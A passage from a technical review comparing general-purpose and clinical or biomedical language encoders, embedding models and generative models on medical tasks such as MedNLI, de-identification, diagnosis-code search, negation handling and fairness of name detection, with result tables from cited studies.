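or 1.1 percentage points. The 5.1-point gap between BERT and the best ClinicalBERT is well outside that range, but the 1.9 points between BioBERT and that ClinicalBERT are less certain. Nam, Yoon and Jung (2019), in *Surf at MEDIQA 2019*, repeated part of the comparison and found a smaller benefit from biomedical training. BERT scored 77.49% and BioBERT 79.04%, a gain of 1.55 points, about half of what Alsentzer and colleagues had found.

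Nam and colleagues also found that labelled examples from outside medicine could help. They fine-tuned BioBERT on two large collections of everyday sentence pairs before fine-tuning it on MedNLI. Without pretraining on clinical notes, it then scored 82.63%, almost the same as the best ClinicalBERT. General BERT benefited less and reached 78.62% at best.

Biomedical training made the encoder slightly worse at everyday language. On the two collections of everyday pairs, BioBERT scored 81.2% and 89.1%, compared with 83.5% and 90.4% for BERT.

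### De-identification and MIMIC's placeholders

On the i2b2 2006 de-identification task, clinical training lowered BERT's F1 from 93.9 to 91.5, widening its gap to a perfect score by about 40%. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the drop to MIMIC's notes, in which placeholders replace names. The i2b2 notes contain realistic invented names, which rarely or never appeared in the clinical text the model was trained on.

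This explanation fits the 2006 result, but the harm was not consistent. The ClinicalBERT that started from BioBERT lost only 0.1 points on the same task, and on the 2014 task all the models scored within half a point of each other. Placeholders may mostly keep clinical training from helping with names, not necessarily make the encoder worse.

Results for later encoders are mixed. Sounack and colleagues tested de-identification on nursing notes with realistic invented names. General ModernBERT scored 78.3, above ClinicalBERT (74.2) and BioBERT (74.3). Clinical ModernBERT, which was trained on MIMIC-IV notes with blanks for names, scored only 44.4. BioClinical ModernBERT scored 82.7, which Sounack and colleagues attribute partly to training collections that contain invented names, such as CheXpert Plus, a set of chest X-ray reports.

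CheXpert Plus supplied only about 2% of that model's clinical text, and Sounack and colleagues did not train a version without it. Clinical-Longformer, an older model whose clinical text came entirely from MIMIC-III, scored almost as high, at 82.3. Placeholders evidently do not stop an encoder from learning to find names during fine-tuning. Clinical ModernBERT's very low score probably has other causes too, such as its short training passages or the mismatch between its released settings and ModernBERT's design.

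Alsentzer and colleagues suggested replacing the placeholders with invented names before pretraining. This is still a sensible precaution, because it needs no extra notes and would make the training text more like the records that a de-identification system processes.

### ModernBERT with and without medical training

Sounack and colleagues (2025) made the best-matched comparison, testing ModernBERT against BioClinical ModernBERT in base and large sizes. They fine-tuned each model five times from different random starting points and reported the median score.

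The tasks cover research abstracts (ChemProt), patients' conditions in long hospital notes (Phenotype), changes described in chest X-ray reports, social history such as smoking and housing, and de-identification.

| Task | Base, general | Base, adapted | Shortfall removed | Large, general | Large, adapted | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 89.5 | 89.9 | 4% | 90.2 | 90.8 | 6% |
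| Phenotype | 48.4 | 58.1 | 19% | 58.3 | 60.8 | 6% |
| Chest X-ray changes | 94.0 | 95.1 | 18% | 94.4 | 95.1 | 13% |
| Social History | 53.1 | 58.5 | 12% | 54.8 | 57.1 | 5% |
| De-identification | 78.3 | 82.7 | 20% | 82.1 | 83.8 | 9% |

The adapted model scored higher than the general encoder in all ten comparisons, but its advantage was smaller among the large models. The average gap was 4.2 points for the base models and 1.6 for the large ones. The gap grew with size only on ChemProt, from 0.4 to 0.6 points. A larger general encoder can probably learn more from the medical text already in its training data, so adaptation adds less.

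A larger general model can also make up for missing medical training. ModernBERT-large scored about the same as the adapted base model on four of the five tasks and was 3.7 points behind on Social History. However, the large models in the same study were slower, processing 25,800 tokens per second compared with about 76,200 for the base models.

For a single hospital, that difference may be manageable. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* estimates that University of Florida Health, a system with more than 1,000 beds, records about 15 billion tokens of notes a year. At the measured speeds, one graphics processor would take about 2.3 days to process a year of notes with a base model and 6.7 days with a large model.

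#### A newer general encoder against the old ClinicalBERT

The general-purpose ModernBERT-base beat ClinicalBERT on three of the five tasks: ChemProt (89.5 vs. 88.3), Phenotype (48.4 vs. 25.8) and de-identification (78.3 vs. 74.2). ClinicalBERT did better on chest X-ray changes (95.0 vs. 94.0) and Social History (55.2 vs. 53.1). Texts in each of those two tasks average fewer than 60 tokens, so ModernBERT's longer context doesn't help.

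Context length matters most on Phenotype, where the notes average about 3,100 tokens. ClinicalBERT reads at most 512 tokens, roughly the first sixth of an average note, so it misses any condition mentioned only later. But a longer context does not guarantee a better score, since Clinical-BigBird accepts 4,096 tokens and scored only 26.5.

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, PubMedBERT scored 52.0 on Phenotype with the same 512-token limit as ClinicalBERT, so a short context does not rule out a fairly good score. Differences in fine-tuning or scoring between the two studies may therefore explain part of ClinicalBERT's poor result.

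#### Test notes in the training data

BioClinical ModernBERT may have had an unfair advantage. Its pretraining data probably included some of the test passages, though not the answers, so the model could have learned some of their wording. The Phenotype notes come from MIMIC-III and the Social History sections from MTSamples, a public collection of medical transcriptions, and the model was pretrained on both collections. The de-identification notes come from MIMIC-II, an earlier database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III.

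The overlap may matter less than the gains in points suggest. These three tasks gained the most points, but measured by shortfall, the chest X-ray task improved about as much as Phenotype, and its sentences come from a Seattle hospital that is not among the sources of the pretraining data.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* provides stronger evidence, from a version of ModernBERT-base adapted without MIMIC notes. Its 10 billion tokens of training text came from biomedical articles, with extra weight on clinical content, and from medical instructions. It scored 61.3 on Phenotype, compared with 60.7 for BioClinical ModernBERT in the same paper. Another version, trained on five times as much text, a fifth of it from MIMIC-III, scored 61.6. Familiarity with the test notes therefore seems to explain little of the gain on Phenotype, and clinical content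 from published articles may be a good substitute for hospital notes.

The size of the gain is less certain. BioClinical ModernBERT's score of 60.7 is higher than the 58.1 that Sounack and colleagues reported for it, while general ModernBERT has identical scores in both papers on all five tasks. The later paper probably reused the general model's scores, so some of the improvement from 48.4 to 61.3 may come from differences in fine-tuning.

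The Social History result is especially unstable. BioClinical ModernBERT's score fell from 58.5 to 56.0 in the later study's retest, which would reduce the general encoder's deficit from 5.4 points to 2.9. The test set has only 55 short sections, about 2,500 tokens in total, so a few labels can noticeably change the score.

The later study also included six tests on research text. BioClinical ModernBERT beat general ModernBERT on five of them, but PubMedBERT, a model from 2020, beat both on all six. On AnatEM, which tests finding anatomical terms, the general model scored 77.2, BioClinical ModernBERT 79.2 and PubMedBERT 83.3. Training from scratch on research literature appears to prepare a model well for tasks on that literature, even if its design is older and smaller.

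### Why the gap depends on labels and tasks

Fine-tuning can teach an encoder some of what it would otherwise learn from medical text, so skipping domain adaptation should hurt performance most when labeled data is scarce. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, the main 2023 study of this question, supports this. It compared 12 language models on MedNLI, CLIP (finding follow-up instructions), and RadQA (finding the passage in a radiology report that answers a doctor's question).

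Its closest comparison of encoders is between RoBERTa-large and BioClinRoBERTa, which have the same architecture and 345 million parameters each. BioClinRoBERTa was trained on text from PubMed and MIMIC-III.

| Task | RoBERTa-large | BioClinRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, accuracy | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| RadQA, F1 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| CLIP, F1 over all labels | 79.3 | 80.5 |

On RadQA and CLIP, the gap between clinical and other models was widest with only 5% or 10% of the labels and narrowed as the number of labels grew. However, all three tasks use MIMIC text, so familiar wording again gave the clinical models an advantage.

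The study also compared general and clinical versions of T5, a model that combines an encoder with a text generator. On MedNLI, the gap between them fell from 3.7 points with 220 million parameters to 2.3 with 770 million. It shrank only slightly on RadQA, from 4.8 to 4.5, and on CLIP, from 2.6 to 2.1. Increasing model size narrowed the gap much less for T5 than for ModernBERT.

A hospital that trains its own clinical model pays for the computing once, whereas one that uses a larger general model pays a little more each time it processes a note. With P parameters and T tokens, training takes about 6PT calculations and later use about 2PT. The study compared a clinical T5 with 0.77 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens, with a similarly accurate general T5 with 3 billion. Ignoring fine-tuning and differences in vocabulary, the smaller model recovers its training cost when

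6 × 0.77 × 38 = 2 × (3 − 0.77) × T, so T ≈ 39 billion tokens.

At 15 billion tokens a year, this would take just over two and a half years for one task, or less if the hospital used the model for several tasks. A hospital that downloads an existing clinical encoder avoids the training cost.

With plenty of labelled data, a fine-tuned general encoder can nearly match a clinical one. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned versions of BERT-large, a general encoder, and GatorTron-base, a clinical encoder of nearly the same size. GatorTron's training text contained more than 90 billion words, including notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. The five test collections had between 505 and 1,877 notes each, with at least 17,000 labelled concepts. BERT-large averaged an F1 of 87.4 at finding concepts, and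 GatorTron-base averaged 87.7. Both scored about 83 at identifying the relations between concepts.

On the i2b2 2010 challenge, one of the five collections, BERT trailed the best version of ClinicalBERT by 4.3 points in the 2019 tests. In a separate study, BERT-large trailed GatorTron-base by only 0.2 points. The gap was probably smaller partly because the model was larger, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

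On other kinds of task in the 2023 study, GatorTron still beat RoBERTa-large by 3.1 points on MedNLI and 7.5 on RadQA, but scored 0.2 lower on CLIP. One possible explanation is that an encoder can learn from labelled notes which phrases count as problems or treatments, whereas MedNLI and RadQA also require medical knowledge that a few thousand labels cannot cover. A small gap between general and clinical encoders on concept extraction is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on inference.

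### Encoders against large language models

In 2023, fine-tuned clinical encoders were clearly better than large generative models prompted with only instructions and a few examples. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reports that GPT-3 scored 80.5% on MedNLI, compared with 90.0% for BioClinRoBERTa, even though GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters. GPT-3 did better than the fine-tuned clinical models only on RadQA with 49 labelled questions.

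Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 favour generative models more, especially after fine-tuning. The table shows F1 scores for the best encoder and the best generative model in three studies. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025) tested how well models extract side effects, drugs and symptoms from patients' forum posts.

| Study and task | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted generative model | Best fine-tuned generative model |
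|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Japanese case reports | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.914 |
| Peng and colleagues, clinical concepts | 0.895 | Not compared | 0.898 |
| Peng and colleagues, relations between concepts | 0.866 | Not compared | 0.898 |
| Baroian, forum posts | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.871 |

The results differ most for prompted models, which scored far below encoders on the Japanese case reports and far above them on the forum posts. The number of categories is probably part of the reason. The forum posts have only five, while the case reports have 113, with fine distinctions such as whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else. It is hard to convey all the rules for these categories in a prompt.

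*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, another Japanese study, found that prompting can work well when the task is narrower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a few examples from primary-care notes, scored 0.875, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on 500 notes scored 0.906. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.140, so the study could not establish which was better.

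Baroian's result warrants more caution because the encoders trained for only five rounds with fixed settings, which may have kept their scores low. Baroian also cites an earlier study in which prompted GPT-4 improved from 0.804 to 0.861 but still scored below the BioBERT-based ClinicalBERT. In Baroian's own test, the same ClinicalBERT scored 0.618 and general BERT scored 0.605. The small gap is unsurprising because the test used forum posts by patients, who do not write like clinicians.

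The limit on answer length can also decide whether a generative model outscores an encoder. When Han and colleagues limited answers to 900 tokens, every fine-tuned generative model scored below both BERT models. The answers for about a fifth of the sentences reached the limit, and those sentences contained half of the expressions to be found. Encoders avoid this problem because they label the words of the input instead of writing out a list.

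An encoder that assigns one label to each token cannot mark overlapping concepts. Peng and colleagues give the example of "Currently unemployed", which contains the separate concept "unemployed". Their generative models mostly handled such cases but sometimes listed the same concept more than once.

Skipping medical training appears to hurt generative models even less than it hurts large encoders. Peng and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a version trained further on more than 100 billion words of clinical text. After fine-tuning, the clinical version scored only 0.002 higher on concepts and 0.004 higher on relations. Han and colleagues compared three pairs of medical and general models and found differences of −0.004, 0.001 and 0.007.

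Generative models are more accurate but slower. Peng and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 32 milliseconds per note and GatorTron-base takes 15, on professional processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. None of these studies compared a ModernBERT-style encoder with the strongest generative models of late 2026, so they probably underestimate both kinds of model. Still, fine-tuned generative models outperform encoders consistently enough that developers should no longer assume an encoder will be the most accurate choice for extraction.

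### The share due to ambiguous words

None of these benchmarks separates errors on ambiguous words from other errors. In one MedNLI pair, the model must decide whether "Ruled in for NSTEMI with troponin 0.11" implies that the patient has myocardial ischemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart. It has to recognise NSTEMI as a type of heart attack and know that such attacks involve ischemia. If it gets the answer wrong, the score does not show which step failed.

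Suppose that a share q of the test items depend on an ambiguous term. The total cost is then

cost = q × (cost on those items) + (1 − q) × (cost on the rest).

Nobody has labelled which MedNLI pairs depend on an ambiguous term, so we don't know how much of general BERT's 5.1-point deficit comes from ambiguity. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of the pairs did and general BERT lost 15 points on them, ambiguity would account for 1.5 points of the deficit. On Sung and colleagues' test of ambiguous abbreviations, ClinicalBERT made about 28% fewer errors than BERT, similar to the 23% reduction on MedNLI, so ambiguous abbreviations do not seem to be an unusually large source of the general encoder's disadvantage. The test did not cover ambiguous words such as "discharge".

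Nam and colleagues came closest to removing ambiguity from MedNLI when they replaced abbreviations with their full forms from a medical dictionary. If abbreviations caused much of general BERT's deficit, the replacement should have narrowed its gap with BioBERT.

| Fine-tuning | BERT | BioBERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, original text | 77.49 | 79.04 | 1.55 |
| MedNLI, abbreviations expanded | 77.07 | 79.95 | 2.88 |
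| Everyday pairs, then MedNLI, original text | 77.98 | 82.63 | 4.65 |
| Everyday pairs, then MedNLI, abbreviations expanded | 79.95 | 81.85 | 1.90 |

The gap grew in one case and shrank in the other. A dictionary does not show which meaning of "MS" a note's writer intended, so some of the replacements may have been wrong. Random variation between training runs could also account for much of the change. Nam and colleagues found that the model answered one pair, about a patient who denied headache, nausea and vomiting, correctly before the expansion and incorrectly after it. The pair contained no abbreviations, so only the model's training examples had changed.

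## Search and similarity scoring without fine-tuning

Search systems often have no labelled examples for fine-tuning, so they compare a frozen encoder's vectors directly. The results depend on how earlier training arranged those vectors. Evaluation tools, including some fairness audits, score text the same way.

In published tests of search and similarity scoring without fine-tuning, general models have beaten clinical ones by as much as 20 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from a kind of training that the clinical models never had.

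### From a passage to a ranked list

The software first has to reduce an encoder's token vectors to one vector for the whole passage. It can average them or take the vector of the special marker at the start. With a model that reads only from left to right, it usually takes the vector of the last token, because only that one reflects the whole passage. The software then compares two passage vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

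cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

A hospital can compute the vectors of its stored notes once and keep them. For each search, the encoder processes only the query, and the software returns the notes whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

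The scale of a similarity score depends on the model, so the score can't be read as a percentage. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) ran general models on pairs of sentences that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 out of 1 for similarity. Most models scored these unrelated pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, but models from the E5 family scored them between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean a close match in one model and unrelated text in another.

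### Contrastive training

Masked language modelling does not train an encoder to give similar passages nearby vectors, because its loss never compares the vectors of two passages. ClinicalBERT could accurately predict the words around "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and still give the two phrases distant vectors.

Contrastive training adds the missing comparison. The training data are pairs of passages that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. For each query qᵢ in a batch, the model has to pick out its partner pᵢ from the partners of all the queries. The loss is

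Lᵢ = −log [exp(cos(qᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)/τ)], summed over all partners j in the batch,

where τ is a fixed setting that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose that τ is 0.05 and the batch contains only one wrong partner. If the right partner scores 0.8 and the wrong one 0.7, the fraction in the brackets is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the fraction falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.1. Training reduces the loss by moving the right partner closer to the query and the wrong one away. SapBERT's training on synonyms follows the same principle, but with single names instead of passages.

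Developers call a model trained to produce such passage vectors an embedding model. ClinicalBERT is not one, but people still compare its vectors. In *KEEP*, Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues (2025) ran diagnosis descriptions through a frozen Bio_ClinicalBERT. For each of eight conditions, such as asthma and type 2 diabetes, they checked whether the vectors of known related conditions were closer to that condition's vector than 95% of the vectors of randomly chosen conditions were. On average, 24% of related conditions passed this test, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

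GloVe, an older method trained only on which diagnoses occurred in the same patients, reached 71%. It had an advantage because its training data came from UK Biobank, the collection of British health records also used in the test. Related diseases can also have very different names, which limits any method based on their descriptions. The result shows a weakness in ClinicalBERT's vectors, but Elhussein and colleagues did not test general BERT, so it is unclear whether clinical training caused that weakness.

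### Reworded diagnosis codes

The best-known result in favour of general models comes from *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search* (Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested 19 frozen models on ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the descriptions of 100 randomly chosen codes ten times each. For example, "Traumatic amputation of shoulder and upper arm" became "Shoulder and upper arm amputated due to trauma". Each model then had to find the code whose description was nearest to the new wording. The table shows eight of the models.

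| Model | Main training text | Contrastive training | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina v2 | General | Yes | 84.0% |
| E5-small | General | Yes | 82.6% |
| S-PubMedBERT | Biomedical, then general pairs | Yes | 78.1% |
| MiniLM-L12 | General | Yes | 74.6% |
| "ClinicalBERT" | Clinical | No | 64.4% |
| BERT | General | No | 52.1% |
| BioBERT | General, then biomedical | No | 50.5% |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical | No | 48.9% |

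The "ClinicalBERT" in this test is a third model of that name, separate from those of Alsentzer and Huang. It scored highest among the clinical models, but almost 20 points below the best general one.

Among models without contrastive training, the choice between general and medical training text made little difference. BERT scored slightly above BioBERT and PubMedBERT. For the two models designed for long passages, the general version of Longformer scored 1.7 points above its clinical version, but the clinical version of BigBird scored 2.2 points above its general version. Contrastive training made a much larger difference. S-PubMedBERT is PubMedBERT with further training on MS MARCO, a general collection of search questions and passages. It scored 29 points higher than PubMedBERT, with no additional medical text in its training.

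Excoffier and colleagues give two explanations for their result. The first is that the best models were trained to compare sentences, which the PubMedBERT pair supports well. The second is that clinical models learn from too little text, and too narrow a range, to handle the everyday words in medical phrases. The evidence for the second is weaker. It rests partly on Jina's 6-point lead over S-PubMedBERT, but those two models also differ in design and contrastive training, and S-PubMedBERT beat both versions of MiniLM. Excoffier and colleagues counted S-PubMedBERT as a general model. If it is counted as medical, the gap between the best general and the best medical model shrinks from about 20 points to 6.

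Individual errors suggest that some models matched wording more than meaning. Given "Heart deterioration", the three best general models all found heart failure, but ClinicalBERT returned the code for the toxic effect of detergents, possibly because "deterioration" and "detergents" begin with the same letters. Given "Heart collapse", the three general models returned a collapsed lung, while the three best medical models found heart failure. All three general models were right and all three medical ones wrong on 87 of the 1,000 rewordings, while the opposite, as with "Heart collapse", happened on only 2. None of the six recognised "Pregnancy in the wrong place" as ectopic pregnancy.

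### Medical training on top of a general embedding model

A fairer test of medical training would keep the starting embedding model and contrastive objective the same and change only the training text. Young and Matthews (2025) came close in *CardioEmbed*. They continued the contrastive training of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model, on sentences from seven cardiology textbooks, paired with paraphrases written by generative models. The training took 11 hours on one GPU. They then tested each model in the comparison on matching 6,259 other sentences from the same textbooks with their paraphrases.

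| Model | Specialisation | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| MedTE | Medicine | 83.66% |
| MedEmbed-base | Medical search | 91.58% |
| GTE-Base | None | 92.28% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 93.83% |
| CardioEmbed | Cardiology | 99.60% |

Young and Matthews attribute about 10 points of CardioEmbed's lead over MedTE to its stronger base model, Qwen3, and about 6 to the cardiology training. The 10-point difference is hard to interpret because MedTE and Qwen3 differ in size, design and training text. Size alone probably does not explain it, because GTE-Base is far smaller than Qwen3 but scored only 1.6 points lower.

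Cardiology training produced a clearer gain, reducing wrong matches from about 386 to 25. But the paper calls the untrained baseline "Qwen3-8B-Base", which normally means the language model before any contrastive training. If the researchers tested that version, the 6-point gain combines the effects of contrastive training and cardiology text. The test also favoured CardioEmbed, which had been trained on other sentences from the same books. On NFCorpus, a broader test of medical search, it scored only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Young and Matthews attribute this to specialisation, but they list no NFCorpus score for Qwen3, so the cardiology training may not be the cause.

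In *MedHEB*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on more varied text. Most of MedHEB's 107 search tasks, drawn from 54 datasets, involve images such as X-rays and scans. Only seven match text with text, such as a question with its answer or a radiologist's findings with the summary that follows. On these seven, the general model Qwen3-VL-Embedding with 8 billion parameters ranked the right passage first 64.7% of the time, and 70.6% after contrastive training on MedHEB's own training data. The version with 2 billion parameters gained more, rising from 57.3% to 65.8%, just as the smaller ModernBERT gained more from medical training in the fine-tuned tests. Six of the seven text tasks use datasets that also supplied training examples, so familiarity with those datasets probably accounts for part of both gains.

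Medical training helped only when it resembled the task. In a smaller experiment with the 2-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that training on medical text raised its score on the text tasks from 58.5% to 60.9%, while training on two-dimensional medical images alone lowered it to 56.5%. The model's design mattered more than either kind of training. MedSigLIP, a medical model that encodes images and text separately, scored 11.4% on the text tasks, and its general counterpart, SigLIP, scored 9.5%, so medical training did not cause MedSigLIP's low score. MedHEB did not include BERT, ClinicalBERT or similar text encoders.

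### Clinical coding in Spanish

Language can matter more than either domain or model size. In *Small data but Specific*, Rey-Blanco and Cruz (2026) tested how well several systems matched 3,664 phrases from Spanish case reports to Spain's version of the ICD-10 codes. They compared three ready-made embedding models with BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight. They also built their own system by contrastively training a Spanish biomedical encoder on 19,502 examples that a Gemini model wrote in six languages. The table shows F1 for the exact code and for its first three characters, which identify the general disease.

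| System | Exact code | First three characters |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, general | 0.161 | 0.317 |
| BioBERT, trained to compare sentences | 0.193 | 0.314 |
| MiniLM, general | 0.225 | 0.371 |
| BM25, shared words only | 0.239 | 0.376 |
| Spanish encoder | 0.359 | 0.617 |
| Spanish encoder with reranker | 0.709 | 0.823 |

BioBERT scored between the two general models on exact codes, and none of the three did better than counting shared words. Rey-Blanco and Cruz blame the mostly English training of these models, whose tokenizers may split Spanish terms such as "broncoaspiración" into too many pieces. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test in English or include a general multilingual model, so their results cannot separate the effect of language from that of medical training.

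The jump in the last row comes from a reranker, a second model that processes the phrase and one candidate description together and scores the match. An encoder converts each text into a vector separately, so a small difference that determines the correct code can be lost. For example, brucellosis due to *Brucella suis* and brucellosis due to *Brucella melitensis* have different codes but nearly identical descriptions. The Spanish encoder placed the right code among its first ten results for 71% of the phrases but ranked it first for only 36%. The reranker was trained on groups of such neighbouring codes.

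The score of 0.709 overestimates performance on new text because the reranker's training examples included phrases from the same collection. The reranker raised F1 from 0.603 to 0.776 on DISTEMIST, another Spanish collection, which it had not trained on.

### Opposite statements with similar vectors

A single word can also reverse the meaning of a passage. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" share a topic and most of their words, and embedding models trained on either medical or general text tend to place them close together.

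Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, ran into this problem when they used 15 generative models to extract facts from pathology and radiology reports. They scored free-text answers by their cosine similarity to the answers of human annotators. To choose an encoder for the scoring, they compared two general models with a medical version of EmbeddingGemma on 16 pairs of phrases, including these seven:

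| Pair | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical EmbeddingGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Cold / Common cold | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Suspicion of tumour / Metastasis | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
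| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model because it gave high similarity scores to synonyms and abbreviations, but it also gave high scores to almost every other pair. "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck" scored higher than "Renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation.

A better measure is how well each model separates matching pairs from non-matching ones. Eleven of the 16 pairs match exactly or nearly in meaning, while the bladder and suspicion pairs clearly do not. The medical model scored 8 of the 11 matching pairs above both of those mismatches, compared with 7 for MPNet and 6 for MiniLM. By this measure, its advantage on these few hand-picked examples is small. All three models scored both negated pairs above the two mismatches, and any threshold that rejected the negated pairs would also reject many correct matches.

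For English reports on soft-tissue tumours, the study's best generative model had a similarity score of 0.90 on naming the disease, about the same as the agreement between human annotators (0.89). A score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the names were right, since two unrelated parts of the body can score 0.77. Spaanderman and colleagues advise using fixed categories, such as "yes", "no" and "not specified", wherever negation or uncertainty matters.

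Cao found the same weakness on a larger scale in everyday English, using software to negate one sentence from each pair in a standard collection. For example, "The horse is white" became "The horse is not white". The models placed the original sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair in 52% of cases where people had rated the pair as roughly similar, and in about 23% even where people had rated it as nearly equivalent.

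Contrastive training probably contributes to the problem. The wrong partners in a batch are usually about other subjects, so a model can reject them by topic and seldom has to account for the word "not". *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) explains why adding negated sentences as wrong partners, which seems an obvious remedy, can backfire with medical reports. "No pneumothorax" is a wrong partner for an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, but it correctly describes every X-ray in the batch without one.

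Cao significantly improved the handling of negation without changing the models, by giving more weight to the vector entries that best distinguished paraphrases from negations. This suggests that the vectors already contained the information but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a similar failure in image search, where a chest X-ray model often returned images of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) for queries that ruled it out. Training on opposed pairs of descriptions and images raised accuracy on negated and mixed queries by nearly 15% but slightly lowered it on positive ones.

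### When a general model is the better choice

General models clearly outperform medical models when only the general models have had contrastive training. For search without fine-tuning, a hospital should therefore prefer a general embedding model to ClinicalBERT, even if ClinicalBERT does better after fine-tuning. When both kinds of model have had contrastive training, which kind scores higher varies from test to test, and further training a general embedding model on medical text has improved its results on similar text. The evidence does not support preferring a general embedding model to a medical one built on the same base.

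These tests also provide little evidence about how models handle ambiguous terms, because the official description of a diagnosis code has to identify one condition and textbooks usually spell terms out. None of the studies reports a separate score for words or abbreviations with several meanings. One rewording in the ICD-10-CM test used "IUP" for intrauterine pregnancy, and the three best general models found the right code while the three best medical ones did not. But the rest of the phrase mentioned an ectopic pregnancy in the left tube, which supplied most of the information needed to choose the code.

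Spaanderman and colleagues included "Cold" and "Common cold" as an example of ambiguity, and the medical model's score of 0.91 was the highest. That score is appropriate only if the writer meant the illness. In the emergency message "MCP, pale, cld", "cld" describes the patient's skin, so a high similarity to "common cold" would be an error. The comparison did not include a pair of that kind.

A proper test would compare a passage that matches the query's meaning with one that repeats its ambiguous word in a different sense. For the query "scant discharge from sternal wound", the passage "slight drainage from chest incision" should score higher than "discharge home after sternal wound repair". The wrong passage repeats three of the query's main words, so an encoder that relies on wording or topic will probably choose it.

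## Unequal errors when people's names are also words or drugs

Many people have names that are also ordinary words. If de-identification software mistakes such a name for an ordinary word, it leaves the name in a record that a hospital may then share. Drug-extraction software can also mistake a name for a drug and report a medicine that the patient did not take.

In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020), Hartman, Howell and colleagues trained a neural network on hospital notes from the i2b2 2014 challenge. It found 99.1% of the identifying details in the test notes. Apart from a few initials and fragments, the nine names it missed were all dictionary words, as in "saw Guy in PT" and "Strong to cover for". It also wrongly labelled "Foley" (a urinary catheter), "St. Jude" (a make of heart valve) and "Bruce" (a treadmill test) as people, which would have removed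 useful medical information.

### How ambiguity turns into a gap between groups

These errors become unfair when they fall more heavily on one group of people. Let q be the share of a group's names that are also words, r₁ the software's recall on those names, and r₂ its recall on other names. Then

recall for the group = q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₂.

Suppose that, in every group, the software's recall is 0.70 on names that are also words and 0.98 on all other names (invented figures). It then misses 2.6% of names in a group where 2% of names are also words, and 6.2% in a group where 15% are. The error rates differ only because the groups have different shares of ambiguous names.

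A gap can also arise when the groups have the same number of ambiguous names. The software may be worse at recognising one group's names because few of them appeared in its training text, in which case r₁ or r₂ differs between groups. To separate the two causes, researchers have to compare groups whose names are all ambiguous.

### An audit of nine de-identification systems

Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) made this comparison as part of a large fairness audit, *In the Name of Fairness*. They compiled 16 sets of names that vary by gender, race, popularity and the decade when they were popular. Each set has 20 first names and 20 surnames, which combine into 400 full names. The researchers linked first names to racial groups using mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. The most popular American names all belonged to the White group, so the comparison by race uses only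 names of medium popularity.

The notes came from 100 discharge records at the hospital group that includes the source of the MIMIC data. Xiao and colleagues marked every name and replaced other identifying details with invented ones. They then filled in the names in each record ten times from each of 16 name sets, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

They measured bias with the recall equality difference, which is the average distance between each group's recall and the recall for all groups together. For a set of groups G,

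recall equality difference = (1/|G|) · Σ |recall(g) − recall(all)|, summed over the groups g in G.

The recall equality difference is the average distance between each group's recall and the overall recall, so it can be small even when one group is at a much larger disadvantage. If four equally large groups have recalls of 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.86, the overall recall is 0.94. The groups differ from it by 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08, an average of 0.04, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is 0.11.

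The nine systems were three general language-processing libraries, three commercial services and three open-source de-identification tools. The last two columns of the table give the recall equality difference.

| System | Type | Precision | Recall | Race gap | Popularity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | General library | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Microsoft | Commercial | 0.664 | 0.960 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
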